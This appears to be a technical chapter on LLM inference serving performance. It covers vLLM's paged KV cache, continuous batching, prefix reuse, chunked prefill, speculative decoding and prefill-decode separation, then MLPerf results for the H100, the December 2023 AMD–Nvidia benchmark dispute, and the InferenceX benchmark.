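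### How batch size sets throughput

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, introduced vLLM and gave the memory needs of OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on a 40 GB A100. The weights take up 26 GB. Each token in the KV cache takes up

2 (key and value) × 5,120 (model width) × 40 (layers) × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes

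The GPU has room for about 15,700 such tokens. Memory bandwidth limits decode, so the shortest possible step is

step time = (weights + KV cache of all requests) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this formula to requests of 500 tokens each, at the GPU's full bandwidth of 1.555 TB/s.

| Requests in batch | Data read per step (GB) | Step time (ms) | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user |
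|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 17.0 | 59 | 59 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 18.6 | 377 | 54 |
| 31 | 38.7 | 24.9 | 1,246 | 40 |

With 31 requests, the GPU produces 21 times as many tokens as with one, while each user's text arrives about a third more slowly. Interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives, usually falls as total throughput rises. A larger batch would raise throughput further, because the arithmetic for 31 requests would take less than 3 of the 25 milliseconds, but the memory is full.

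### Continuous batching

Early engines grouped requests into a batch and ran it until the longest answer was complete, and new requests had to wait until then. If four requests need 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens, such a batch runs for 500 steps, and only 800 of its 2,000 token slots produce useful tokens.

Orca, a 2022 serving system, made scheduling decisions after every step instead, so finished requests left the batch at once and waiting requests took their places. This method, now called continuous batching, also avoids padding requests to the same length.

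Orca's code was not public, so Kwon and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on A100s with real chat conversations. vLLM handled up to 22x as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, an Nvidia library that batched whole requests, and at most 8x as many as a version of Orca that wasted memory the same way FasterTransformer did. In the 22x case, that version of Orca must have been at least 2.7x as fast as FasterTransformer, most likely because of continuous batching.

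### Paged memory for the KV cache

Continuous batching helps only if many requests fit in memory. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, earlier engines reserved one unbroken region of memory for each request's KV cache, large enough for the longest possible answer. With 2,048 tokens reserved per request, only seven requests fit on the A100 in the table. Kwon and colleagues found that 20–38% of the cache memory in such systems held actual tokens.

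vLLM's PagedAttention works like virtual memory in an operating system. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, which can lie anywhere in HBM, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. The engine allocates a new block only when the last one is full, so an answer leaves at most 15 places empty. If memory runs out, vLLM removes some requests' caches and later recomputes them or copies them back from the server's main memory.

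Looking up the blocks made the attention kernel 20–26% slower than FasterTransformer's, but the larger batches more than offset this. On OPT models with 13 to 175 billion parameters, vLLM handled 2.7x to 8x as many chat requests per second as the version of Orca that reserved memory for the maximum length, and 1.7x to 2.7x as many as an idealized version given every answer's length in advance.

These comparisons hold average latency per token roughly equal but set no limit on individual pauses. The results also depend on how scarce memory is. OPT-175B on eight 80 GB A100s left 264 GB for the cache, and with short prompts and answers, vLLM's advantage over all but the most wasteful version of Orca was much smaller.

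### Prefix reuse

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a chatbot's instructions, a shared document or the earlier part of a conversation. Most engines used to discard the KV cache after each answer and compute it again for the next request. SGLang keeps it in a radix tree, where requests that start with the same tokens share a branch. When a request arrives, the engine reuses the cache for the part of the prompt that matches the tree and runs prefill only on the rest. If space runs short, it deletes the least recently used branch ends first.

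This saves work in prefill. It also saves memory, because requests in the same batch can share one copy of the common text, so more requests fit in the batch.

*SGLang* (2023) reports up to 6.4x the throughput of vLLM v0.2.5, with no limit on latency. Most of the tests ran on the A10G, a smaller GPU with 24 GB of memory, and some of the improvement came from features other than the cache, such as faster generation of text in a fixed format. The cache supplied 50–99% of prompt tokens in these tests. Conversations with answers of 256 to 512 tokens showed almost no speedup, because decode took most of the time. During a month of public use on Chatbot Arena, the cache supplied 74% of the prompt tokens for one 33-billion-parameter model and cut the time to the first token by a factor of 1.7 on average.

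Kwon and colleagues tested a simpler form of prefix sharing on an A100, using a translation task and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. vLLM reached 1.67x the throughput of the idealized Orca when all prompts shared a prefix of 80 tokens, and 3.58x when the prefix was 341 tokens. Both gains come partly from paged memory.

### Chunked prefill

Early versions of vLLM ran the whole prefill of a new request before continuing other users' answers, so a long prompt could freeze everyone else's text for several seconds. The first vLLM tests reported averages, which did not show these pauses.

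*SARATHI* (2023) proposed splitting long prompts into chunks and processing each chunk together with ongoing decode work. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a full scheduler on top of vLLM. Each step has a token budget. The scheduler first adds one token for every answer in progress, then fills the rest of the budget with part of a waiting prompt. With a budget of 512 tokens and 32 answers in progress, a 4,800-token prompt takes ten steps of 480 tokens, and the other users keep receiving text during those steps.

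The method uses arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. For Mistral-7B on an A100, the matrix multiplications for one decode token took almost as long as those for 128 prompt tokens. Prefill took up to 25% longer with 512-token chunks, but almost no longer with 2,048-token chunks. In some cases, a chunk of 257 tokens made prefill 32% slower than a chunk of 256 because of the tile sizes that GEMM kernels use.

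Agrawal and colleagues measured capacity, the highest request rate at which 99% of the gaps between tokens stayed below a limit. The table shows their results for chat requests on 80 GB A100s.

| Model | GPUs | Limit on gaps between tokens | Gain over vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 2 | 0.2 seconds | 3.7x |
| Yi-34B | 2 | 1 second | 1.65x |
| Falcon-180B | 8 | 1 second | 3.6x |
| Falcon-180B | 8 | 5 seconds | 1.48x |

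Most of vLLM's pauses fell within the looser limits, so removing them added less capacity. A company that summarizes documents overnight would have gained less than the smallest figures in the table, while a chatbot company would have gained considerably more.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per request in one decode step. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The engine keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one the large model rejects, and replaces that one with a token from the large model. With the usual acceptance rule, the output has the same probability distribution as in ordinary decoding.

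If each guess has a chance *a* of being right and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ

With three guesses and a 70% chance for each, this gives 2.5 tokens. The speedup is lower, since the small model also takes time.

Checking the guesses adds little time only while the arithmetic units are partly idle. With 16-bit weights, the weight multiplications on an H100 become compute-bound at about 295 tokens per step. Three guesses and the token that follows them make four tokens per request, so an H100 reaches its limit at a batch of about 74 requests and an 80 GB A100 at about 38. Speculative decoding therefore suits small batches and users who want fast replies. In October 2024, vLLM's developers announced a best-case speedup of 2.8x.

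### Separate GPUs for prefill and decode

Chunked prefill shortens the interruptions but does not remove them, because every step that includes prompt tokens takes longer. Another solution is to process prompts on one group of GPUs and send the resulting KV cache to a second group, which generates the answers.

*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit of running prefill and decode on separate GPUs, using a 13-billion-parameter model on 80 GB A100s. One GPU running both phases could serve about 1.6 requests per second within the latency limits. A GPU running only prefill could handle 5.6, and one running only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve about 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, which is 2.1 times the rate of a GPU running both phases.

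In full tests on 32 A100s, DistServe handled 2.0x to 4.6x as many chat requests as vLLM and 5.7x as many code-completion requests. Both systems had to keep 90% of requests within limits on the wait for the first token and the average time per later token. For the smallest chat model, these limits were 0.25 and 0.1 seconds. DistServe handled only 1.6x as many code-completion requests as DeepSpeed-MII, an engine that already had chunked prefill. Moving the KV cache between GPUs took less than 0.1% of total request time, even for a 175-billion-parameter model.

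Whether separating prefill from decode helps depends on the latency limits. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation*, simulated Llama 2 70B on a cluster of A100 servers at 12 requests per second. The GPUs that handled both phases used chunked prefill.

| Limit on first token | Limit on time per later token | Requests within both limits, shared GPUs | Requests within both limits, separate GPUs |
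|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 60 ms | 7% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 250 ms | 97% | 42% |
| 6 seconds | 100 ms | 16% | 50% |

Running decode on separate GPUs prevents interruptions but leaves fewer GPUs for prompts, so first tokens take longer. Zuo and colleagues report that their system, which combines the two arrangements, has up to 77% more capacity than existing systems when both limits are moderately strict. Zhong and colleagues note that separation may not be worthwhile for offline work, where only total throughput matters, or for owners of just a few GPUs.

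### vLLM on the H100 from 2024 onward

These methods help only if the GPU never has to wait for its next batch, and by mid-2024 vLLM often made it wait. For the release of v0.6.0 in September 2024, vLLM's developers profiled Llama 3 8B on one H100 and found that GPU computation took only 38% of the running time. The web server that received requests and returned text took 33%, and scheduling took 29%. Both ran on the CPU, mostly in Python.

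vLLM's developers originally tuned it for models such as Llama 13B on the 40 GB A100 and assumed that GPU work would take much longer than CPU work. Faster GPUs and more efficient models shortened the GPU work in each step, so CPU work took up a larger share of the time.

Version 0.6.0 reduced the waiting in several ways:

- The web server moved to a separate process, so it no longer competed with the scheduler.
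- The scheduler could plan several decode steps at once, which raised the throughput of Llama 3 70B on four H100s by 28%.
- The CPU processed the output of one step while the GPU ran the next, which improved the time per token by 8.7% on the same setup.
- The engine reused Python objects instead of creating new ones for each request, which raised throughput by 24%.

Together with smaller changes, these made Llama 3 8B run 2.7x as fast on one H100 in v0.6.0 as in v0.5.3, and Llama 3 70B run 1.8x as fast on four. By Amdahl's law, overlapping all the CPU work with GPU computation could give a speedup of up to 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6x, so removing delays can account for nearly all of the smaller model's gain. The larger model gained less because its GPU steps take longer.

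The throughput tests sent 500 short chat prompts at once, which favors large batches. Planning several steps ahead was off by default. It made text arrive in bursts and delayed new requests when traffic was light.

Much of the gain was vLLM catching up with its competitors. In the same tests, v0.6.0 was only slightly faster than Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM for Llama 3 70B on chat prompts, and slower on a workload with very short answers. H100 owners who already used TensorRT-LLM would have gained little by switching. On a single A100, TensorRT-LLM remained the fastest engine for Llama 3 8B.

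In January 2025, vLLM's developers announced a redesigned engine, V1, which became the default in v0.8.0. V1 runs scheduling and model execution in a dedicated process and handles tasks such as preparing inputs and converting tokens into text in other processes (Red Hat, 2025). It also turned on prefix caching by default. By August 2025, vLLM also offered chunked prefill and speculative decoding, and could run prefill and decode separately.

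In December 2025, vLLM's developers reported that DeepSeek models ran at about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on a cluster of H200s, up from about 1,500 in earlier H200 benchmarks. They credit the 1.5x gain to better kernels and to overlapping communication with arithmetic. H100 owners could not expect the same speed, because the H100 has less memory than the H200.

New model designs can make an engine inefficient again. In 2026, vLLM's developers found that Qwen 3.5 397B spent roughly half its decode time combining results across GPUs, because the engine's kernel fusion did not recognize the model's unusual normalization step. They did not run this test on A100s or H100s, but the same problem can arise on any GPU.

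### Expert parallelism and DeepSeek on 96 H100s

Mixture-of-experts models are particularly hard to serve efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. Most layers contain 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them. A batch of many tokens still uses nearly all the experts, so the GPUs read nearly all the weights while each expert processes only a few tokens.

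Tensor parallelism, which the previous section described for training, gives every GPU a slice of every expert. Expert parallelism gives each GPU a few whole experts instead. A decode step then works as follows in each layer:

1. Each GPU computes attention for its own users, whose KV cache it stores.
2. It sends each token to the GPUs that hold the token's eight experts.
3. Those GPUs run their experts on the tokens they receive from the whole cluster.
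4. They send the results back, and the original GPU combines them.

In May 2025, SGLang's developers used this method and separated prefill from decode to run DeepSeek-V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each (LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025)). Decode on 72 GPUs reached 22,282 tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per H100, which was 5.2x the speed of SGLang with 16-way tensor parallelism. Prefill on 32 GPUs was up to 3.3x as fast.

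LMSYS attributes the decode gain largely to batches four times as large. In 8-bit format, the weights take up about 671 GB, or about 42 GB per GPU when split across 16 GPUs and 9 GB when split across 72. The actual amount per GPU is somewhat higher because each one also keeps its own copy of the attention layers. Splitting the weights across more GPUs leaves more of each GPU's 80 GB for the KV cache, so a batch can include more requests.

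Sharing experts among more users also raises arithmetic intensity, because a GPU reads an expert's weights from HBM once per step, however many tokens the expert receives. An expert receives an average of 576 tokens per step with 256 requests on each of 72 GPUs, but only 32 with 64 requests on each of 16 GPUs.

Throughput rose more than batch size did, so if the batch on each GPU was four times as large, each user's text also arrived about 1.3x as fast. It was still slow for a chatbot. LMSYS reports a wait of 2–5 seconds for the first token and about 0.1 seconds for each later one.

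Two further techniques made large-scale expert parallelism practical. Some experts are much more popular than others, and every GPU waits for the busiest one. A load balancer from DeepSeek stores extra copies of popular experts and spreads the rest more evenly, which made prefill 1.49x and decode 2.54x as fast. The engine also splits each batch in half, so one half can communicate while the other computes. This sped up decode by about 25% with 256 requests per GPU, but slowed it by 27% with 32, because the half-batches were too small for efficient kernels.

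LMSYS tested under favorable conditions, measuring each phase as if the other had unlimited capacity. The two tests used 4 and 9 servers, or 13 in total, but the cluster had only 12, so the reported speeds do not describe the two phases running together. The load balancer also placed experts using data that matched the test, while real traffic changes over time. SGLang's developers were still working on load imbalance in June 2026, when they published two more methods for reducing it (LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026)).

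The 5.2x gain is per GPU on the same hardware, but only operators with enough requests for one model to fill dozens of H100s could get it. An owner of 16 H100s would have had to stay close to the baseline.

### Baselines and latency limits

The gains from different methods cannot simply be multiplied. The product of 4x for paged memory (the top of the 2x to 4x overall range reported by Kwon and colleagues), 6.4x for prefix reuse, 3.7x for chunked prefill and 2.8x for speculative decoding is 265x, but these are best cases on different workloads. The methods also partly rely on the same idle capacity. Larger batches use up the spare arithmetic capacity that speculative decoding needs, and prefix reuse leaves less prefill to divide into chunks.

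Baselines also improve as developers adopt methods from one another's engines. SGLang's developers compared it with vLLM v0.2.5 because later versions had begun to include prefix reuse. A user who updated vLLM regularly would have received many of these methods one at a time, with gains closer to the 1.8x and 2.7x of v0.6.0 or the 1.5x of late 2025 than to the 22x over FasterTransformer.

Default settings can distort a comparison even between mature engines. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared vLLM 0.6.3 with SGLang 0.4.1 on an L4, a small 24 GB GPU. With 8,192-token prompts that were 90% identical, vLLM's median wait for the first token was 64 times as long as SGLang's. Most of this gap came from default settings rather than the cache, because SGLang used chunked prefill by default on this GPU and vLLM did not.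 With the same setting on both, the ratio fell to 3.9, and in another test, near the limit of what vLLM could handle, SGLang's throughput advantage fell from 22% to under 5%.

In that second test, the median wait with vLLM was still 12 times as long, even though its throughput was only 4.4% lower. vLLM could not quite keep up with the incoming requests, so a queue grew for as long as the test ran. Anwar and Keshvadi estimate the extra wait for a request that arrives halfway through as

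extra wait = *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) × *T* ÷ 2

where *δ* is the shortfall in throughput and *T* is the length of the test. A 4.4% shortfall adds about 14 seconds in a ten-minute test and 7 seconds in a five-minute one, compared with SGLang's median wait of about one second. The formula somewhat overestimates the measured waits, because some requests in the test began only after earlier ones had finished. A software update that raises throughput by 5% can thus appear to cut latency by more than 90% if the old version was just past its limit, and the apparent gain grows with the length of the benchmark.

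## TensorRT-LLM and the H100 in MLPerf Inference

TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, first appeared in MLPerf Inference in March 2024, when it made the H100 up to 2.9x as fast as in Nvidia's previous entry for the same model. Later gains were smaller, and the first was large partly because the previous entry was slow.

### The H100's record by round

The H100 entered MLPerf Inference in round v2.1, in September 2022. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia* reports that by v3.0, in April 2023, new software had made it 7% faster in recommendation and 54% faster in object detection, with gains between those figures in four other tasks. None of these tasks used a large language model. MLCommons added GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that summarizes news articles, in v3.1 (September 2023), and Llama 2 70B in v4.0 (March 2024).

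| Task | Rounds | Months | Offline gain | Server gain | Total offline gain | Total server gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six older tasks | v2.1 to v3.0 | 7 | 1.07x–1.54x (scenarios not separated) | – | – | – |
| GPT-J | v3.1 to v4.0 | 6 | 2.4x | 2.9x | 2.4x | 2.9x |
| GPT-J | v4.0 to v5.0 | 12 | 1.21x | 1.31x | 2.9x | 3.8x |
| Llama 2 70B | v4.0 to v4.1 | 5 | 1.12x | 1.05x | 1.12x | 1.05x |
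| Llama 2 70B | v4.1 to v5.0 | 7 | About 1.35x | 1.44x | About 1.5x | 1.5x |

For v5.0, in April 2025, Nvidia gives only total gains, which are 2.9x and 3.8x for GPT-J and up to 1.5x for Llama 2 70B. Dividing the GPT-J totals by the earlier gains gives the gains in its second interval. For Llama 2 70B, xpu.pub's *Nvidia Blackwell Shines, AMD MI325X Debuts in Latest MLPerf* (2025) reports a 44% server gain since v4.1. Multiplied by the earlier 1.05x gain, this gives 1.51x, which matches Nvidia's total. The offline figure is an estimate based on xpu.pub's finding that the H200 was only 6% ahead of the H100's new scores.

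GPT-J's gain over the second interval probably comes partly from a faster GPU. Nvidia describes the 2.9x and 3.8x as gains "on Hopper," a family that includes the H200, and xpu.pub reports that Nvidia updated its H100 results in v5.0 only for Llama 2 70B. The GPT-J totals therefore seem to compare 2025 results on an H200 with 2023 results on an H100. In a table of v5.0 results on Hugging Face, Cisco's H200 system ran GPT-J 6% faster than its H100 system in the offline scenario and 5% faster in the server scenario. Removing that difference leaves second-interval gains of about 1.14x and 1.24x, respectively.

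Performance on GPT-J thus rose far more in the first six months than in the following year. On Llama 2 70B, server performance rose 5% in five months and then 44% in the next seven. By then it was three years since Nvidia had announced the H100, so the gains did not shrink steadily as the chip aged. They also depended on which models Nvidia's engineers worked on. xpu.pub suspects that Nvidia worked on Llama 2 70B because it expected AMD to submit results for its new MI325X on that test.

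Other companies' H100 servers gained less. In v4.1, Nvidia's eight H100s produced 21,605 tokens per second in the server scenario and 24,525 offline, according to TechSpot. In v5.0, Cisco's eight H100s produced 26,599 and 30,900, or 1.23 and 1.26 times as many. Cisco's server score was about 15% below Nvidia's score of roughly 31,100 in the same round. On Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, Cisco's v5.0 scores were only 5% (server) and 1% (offline) above Nvidia's v4.1 scores.

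### What TensorRT-LLM changed

TensorRT-LLM compiles a model in advance for a particular GPU and a specified range of uses. A build command that Nvidia published for Llama 2 70B in December 2023 sets the number of GPUs at eight and limits batches to 14 requests, prompts to 2,048 tokens and answers to 128 tokens. With these limits set, the compiler can choose kernels for the expected matrix sizes and fuse neighboring operations before the first request arrives, but a different GPU or a higher limit requires a new build. The command also turns on a fused attention kernel for prefill and removes padding from prompts to avoid unnecessary computation.

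TensorRT-LLM has a decode attention kernel called XQA that supports grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads and eight key-value heads. A kernel that handles a group of eight query heads together needs to read their keys and values from HBM only once, whereas one that handles each head separately might read them eight times. In FP8, the shared reading raises the arithmetic intensity of decode attention from 2 operations per byte to 16. That is still far below the H100's ridge point, so the kernel remains memory-bound, but it moves much less data. Nvidia credits improvements to XQA and additional layer fusions for Llama 2 70B's utilization gains of 1.12x and 1.05x in v4.1.

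The larger gain in v5.0 was also mainly one of utilization. Nvidia lists better GEMM and attention kernels, more fusion and chunked prefill, and says that improvements to pipeline parallelism played an important role. The H100's memory explains why the division of the model matters. In FP8, the weights of Llama 2 70B take up 70 GB, which leaves at most 10 GB on an 80 GB H100. Each token in the KV cache takes up

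2 (key and value) × 80 (layers) × 8 (key-value heads) × 128 (head size) × 1 byte = 163,840 bytes

One H100 therefore has room for about 61,000 tokens. Two H100s that share the weights have room for about 550,000, or 275,000 each, so they can run much larger batches.

Tensor parallelism needs 160 all-reduce operations in each step of this model, while pipeline parallelism on two GPUs needs only one transfer between them. With pipeline parallelism, however, one GPU sits idle unless the software keeps at least two batches in progress. Better scheduling can reduce this idle time without changing the arithmetic.

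The gains from lower precision are easier to see in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. Between v4.0 and v4.1, the H100 became 1.25x as fast offline and 1.17x as fast in the server scenario. Nvidia attributes the largest part of this to using FP8 in the UNet, the network that repeatedly removes noise from an image. The previous entry had already used 8-bit integers for part of that network, so the gain was smaller than a full switch from 16 bits might have given. Nvidia also moved the decoder, which produces the final image, from 32-bit numbers to a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit ones. This made the decoder 70% faster but the whole task only 4% faster, so by Amdahl's law the decoder had taken about 9% of the total time.

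Nvidia achieved larger gains from reducing computation in MLPerf's open division, where submitters may alter the model. In v4.0, it removed half of the weights in most of Llama 2 70B's matrices so that the H100 could use structured sparsity. Throughput rose 33%, partly because the smaller model fit on one GPU. Accuracy met the closed division's strictest limit, but the model wrote shorter answers. In another entry, Nvidia reused intermediate results between the steps of Stable Diffusion XL, which halved the UNet's computation and raised throughput by 74%. The closed-division gains in the table exclude both speedups because they came from changing the model.

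### The baseline effect in GPT-J

A gain measured from a benchmark's first round is larger if the first entry was weak. Nvidia's first GPT-J entry was unusually weak because TensorRT-LLM was not ready when v3.1 results were due in August 2023. Nvidia announced the library at about the time those results came out in September, and wrote that it more than doubled the inference performance of H100s that customers already owned.

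If that doubling applied to GPT-J, most of the first jump was available within weeks of the baseline. The next half year of tuning would then have added at most 1.2x offline and 1.45x in the server scenario. An H100 owner who adopted TensorRT-LLM as soon as it came out would have gained only this later part from software updates.

The switch to FP8 probably explains little of the jump. Nvidia used a mix of FP8 and FP16 in its v3.1 entry and stored the KV cache in FP8, which made larger batches possible. The cache matters a lot for GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 4,096 values each and no shared key-value heads. Its cache holds about 229,000 values per token, 1.4 times as many as Llama 2 70B's, although GPT-J has less than a tenth of the parameters. Even if the first entry had used 16 bits throughout, halving the size of every number would have directly given at most about 2x, so the rest of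 the 2.4x and 2.9x gains would have needed another source.

Continuous batching, which Nvidia calls in-flight batching, is a more likely cause, together with a paged KV cache. Nvidia lists both among the features behind the v4.0 results, along with XQA and FP8. The server and offline scores support this explanation, because adding requests to a running batch reduces the disadvantage of the server scenario, where requests arrive over time. In v5.0, Cisco's H200s ran GPT-J about as fast in the server scenario as offline. Dividing that server-to-offline ratio by Nvidia's total gains implies that the 2023 server score was about 77% of the offline score.

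Llama 2 70B had a stronger baseline because Nvidia already used TensorRT-LLM for its first entry. The total gain after a year was about 1.5x, compared with 2.4x to 2.9x for GPT-J after six months. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, but it suggests that 1.5x is closer to what mature software could still add.

Nvidia's launch figures for the library also combined gains from software and hardware. Nvidia reported that an H100 with TensorRT-LLM ran GPT-J up to 8x as fast as an older GPU without it. If the software alone more than doubled the H100's speed, the H100 with the earlier software was less than 4x as fast as the older GPU.

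### The H200's memory and power

The H200 has 1.8 times the H100's memory and 1.4 times its memory bandwidth. In MLPerf Inference v4.0, Nvidia found that the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 28% faster than the H100 at the same 700-watt limit. The model fit on a single H200, so it needed no communication between GPUs, and the higher bandwidth sped up the memory-bound parts of the work.

Nvidia also tested the H200 with custom cooling and a 1,000-watt limit. This raised performance another 11% in the server scenario and 14% offline, bringing the H200's lead over the H100 to 43% and 45%. The extra power helped because the H200's larger memory had left it limited mainly by arithmetic speed. H100 owners get none of this 43–45% gain on their existing hardware.

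The cooling also affects Nvidia's v4.1 claim that the H200 delivered up to 1.5x the H100's performance. For Llama 2 70B, Nvidia lists 32,790 tokens per second from eight H200s at 1,000 watts, 1.52x the H100's server score. At 700 watts, the H200s reached 29,228 tokens per second, or 1.35x the H100's score.

After v5.0, Nvidia's *Speed Demon* reported that the H100's performance on Llama 2 70B had risen 1.5x in a year and that the H200 "extends that increase to 1.6x." The 1.6x figure compares a new H200 result with an old H100 one, so it includes a change of hardware. Eight H200s produced 33,072 tokens per second in the server scenario of v5.0, while the H100's v4.0 score works out to about 20,600. AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) nevertheless presented Hopper's 60% gains on some benchmarks as a reminder of what software can do. The article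 also reports that the best Llama 2 70B score from any submitter rose 3.3x over the year, but that figure includes new GPUs and the FP4 format.

Software made up for much of the H100's smaller memory. At equal power in v4.1, the H200 was 35% faster than the H100 in the server scenario and 28% faster offline, but by v5.0 its lead was only about 6%. Nvidia does not state the H200's power limit in v5.0. If it was higher than the H100's, the lead at equal power would be smaller. Better pipeline parallelism probably helped narrow the gap, because only the H100 needed to split the model across GPUs.

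### Hopper results after v5.0

The GPT-J series ended in September 2025, when MLCommons replaced the model with Llama 3.1 8B in v5.1. For that round, Nvidia published Hopper figures mainly as a baseline for Blackwell. An eight-GPU H200 server ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 1,253 tokens per second per GPU in the offline scenario and 556 in the server scenario. DeepSeek-R1 was new to MLPerf, so there was no earlier Hopper result to compare with.

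Software could still make one H200 server faster than another in the same round. In v6.0 (April 2026), Red Hat used vLLM to run the speech-recognition model Whisper on eight H200s at 36,396 tokens per second, 13% faster than the next-best H200 entry. Red Hat attributes its results to systematically testing vLLM's settings. By v6.1 (September 2026), Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* no longer gave Hopper figures and instead reported software gains for newer systems.

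### The December 2023 dispute with AMD

Software can change how two companies' chips compare as much as it can change one chip's performance over time. On December 6, 2023, AMD launched the MI300X and said that a server with eight of them ran Llama 2 70B 1.4 times as fast as one with eight H100s. Both servers used vLLM and 16-bit numbers, and processed one request at a time, with a 2,048-token prompt and a 128-token answer.

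SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considered the 40% advantage reasonable because memory bandwidth limits decode speed for a single request, and the MI300X has 60% more bandwidth than the H100. But it said the H100 would have had somewhat better latency with TensorRT-LLM than with vLLM.

Nvidia replied that month that the H100, "if benchmarked properly, is 2x faster." It ran the same model with the same text lengths on eight H100s, using TensorRT-LLM and FP8, and measured 1.7 seconds for a single request. Nvidia estimated the MI300X's performance by running vLLM on its own H100 server and multiplying the result by AMD's claimed speedup, without testing an MI300X.

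Nvidia also published a test with a batch of 14 requests and a limit of 2.5 seconds per response. Its server handled more than five requests per second (14 in 2.5 seconds is 5.6), compared with fewer than one when it processed requests one at a time. Throughput was more than nine times as high, while each user waited about 50% longer. This is a realistic way to run a server, but AMD had published no MI300X result for the same conditions.

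AMD (2023) responded on December 15, objecting that Nvidia had replaced vLLM with TensorRT-LLM, compared FP8 on the H100 with FP16 on the MI300X, and converted AMD's relative latency figures into absolute throughput. The conversion does not by itself favor either chip, because throughput for single requests is one divided by latency. The difference in number format matters more. AMD said it used FP16 because the format was popular and vLLM did not yet support FP8.

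AMD also published new measurements with updated MI300X software:

| Source | H100 software and format | MI300X software and format | Result for single requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, December 6 | vLLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | MI300X 1.4x as fast |
| Nvidia's reply | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | vLLM, FP16 (inferred from AMD's claim) | H100 2x as fast |
| AMD, December 15 | vLLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | MI300X 2.1x as fast |
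| AMD, December 15 | TensorRT-LLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | MI300X 1.3x as fast |
| AMD, December 15 | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | vLLM, FP16 | MI300X slightly faster |

AMD's three new results show the effects of software and precision on the H100 separately. Switching from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM at the same 16-bit precision made the H100 1.6x as fast (2.1 ÷ 1.3). Switching to FP8 then increased its speed by a further factor of up to 1.3. AMD's updates also sped up the MI300X. If the H100's vLLM results stayed the same, the MI300X became 1.5x as fast within weeks of the November tests.

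The two companies' figures do not fully agree. If the H100 was twice as fast as AMD's original MI300X result, as Nvidia claimed, it should still have been about 1.3x as fast as the improved MI300X, but AMD measured a small lead for its own chip. Differences in how each company set up vLLM on the H100 may explain this discrepancy, since Nvidia inferred the MI300X's speed from its own vLLM test.

AMD used vLLM on both chips, which kept the engine constant, but vLLM may not have been equally well tuned for both. A buyer would care more about how each chip performs with the best software available for it, as long as the model's answers were equally good. By that standard, TensorRT-LLM was a fair choice for the H100, and the MI300X was at a disadvantage because its software did not yet support FP8.

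Both chips also ran far below their hardware limits. To write 128 tokens, the eight H100s had to read 70 GB of FP8 weights 128 times, which takes about 0.33 seconds at their combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s. Nvidia's time of 1.7 seconds was five times as long. Prefill and communication account for some of the difference, but much of the bandwidth was unused. A few weeks of software work by either company could therefore reverse the ranking.

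AMD first entered the MI300X in MLPerf in August 2024. With both chips using FP8, its result on Llama 2 70B was within 2–3% of that of Nvidia's H100 server, according to AIwire (2024). According to the scores TechSpot lists, the MI300X server with a newer AMD CPU was 2% faster than the H100s in the server scenario and 2% slower offline. In MLPerf v5.0, after the H100's software had improved again, the H100 beat AMD's newer MI325X in the server scenario but not offline.

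The H100 and the MI300X remained nearly tied into 2026. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Llama 3.3 70B, the H100 produced 3% more tokens per GPU when each user received 38 tokens per second. Its lead was 27% at 78 tokens per second per user, even though faster responses require smaller batches, where the MI300X's extra bandwidth should help most.

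## Hopper and Blackwell under repeated benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

MLPerf Inference results appear only about every six months. InferenceX, a free benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, provides more frequent results. It reruns the same models on many GPUs as their software changes, so it can show how much performance improved on older and newer chips over the same months.

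### How InferenceX works

In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) described the first version of a benchmark that ran every night on hundreds of chips. It tested Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, three AMD GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs connected by NVLink. The models were Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI.

The benchmark runs each model with three combinations of prompt and answer length. Prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each represent chat, 1,024-token prompts with 8,192-token answers represent reasoning, and 8,192-token prompts with 1,024-token answers represent summarization. Each run keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, from 4 to 64 in the first version, and the benchmark tries several ways of dividing the model among GPUs.

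The prompts consist of random tokens, so engines cannot reuse the KV cache of earlier requests. This makes runs easier to compare, but it leaves out reuse that saves real chat services a lot of computation. Nvidia and AMD submit the settings for their own chips. SemiAnalysis asked them to stay reasonably close to their public setup guides, but the results still come from well-tuned servers.

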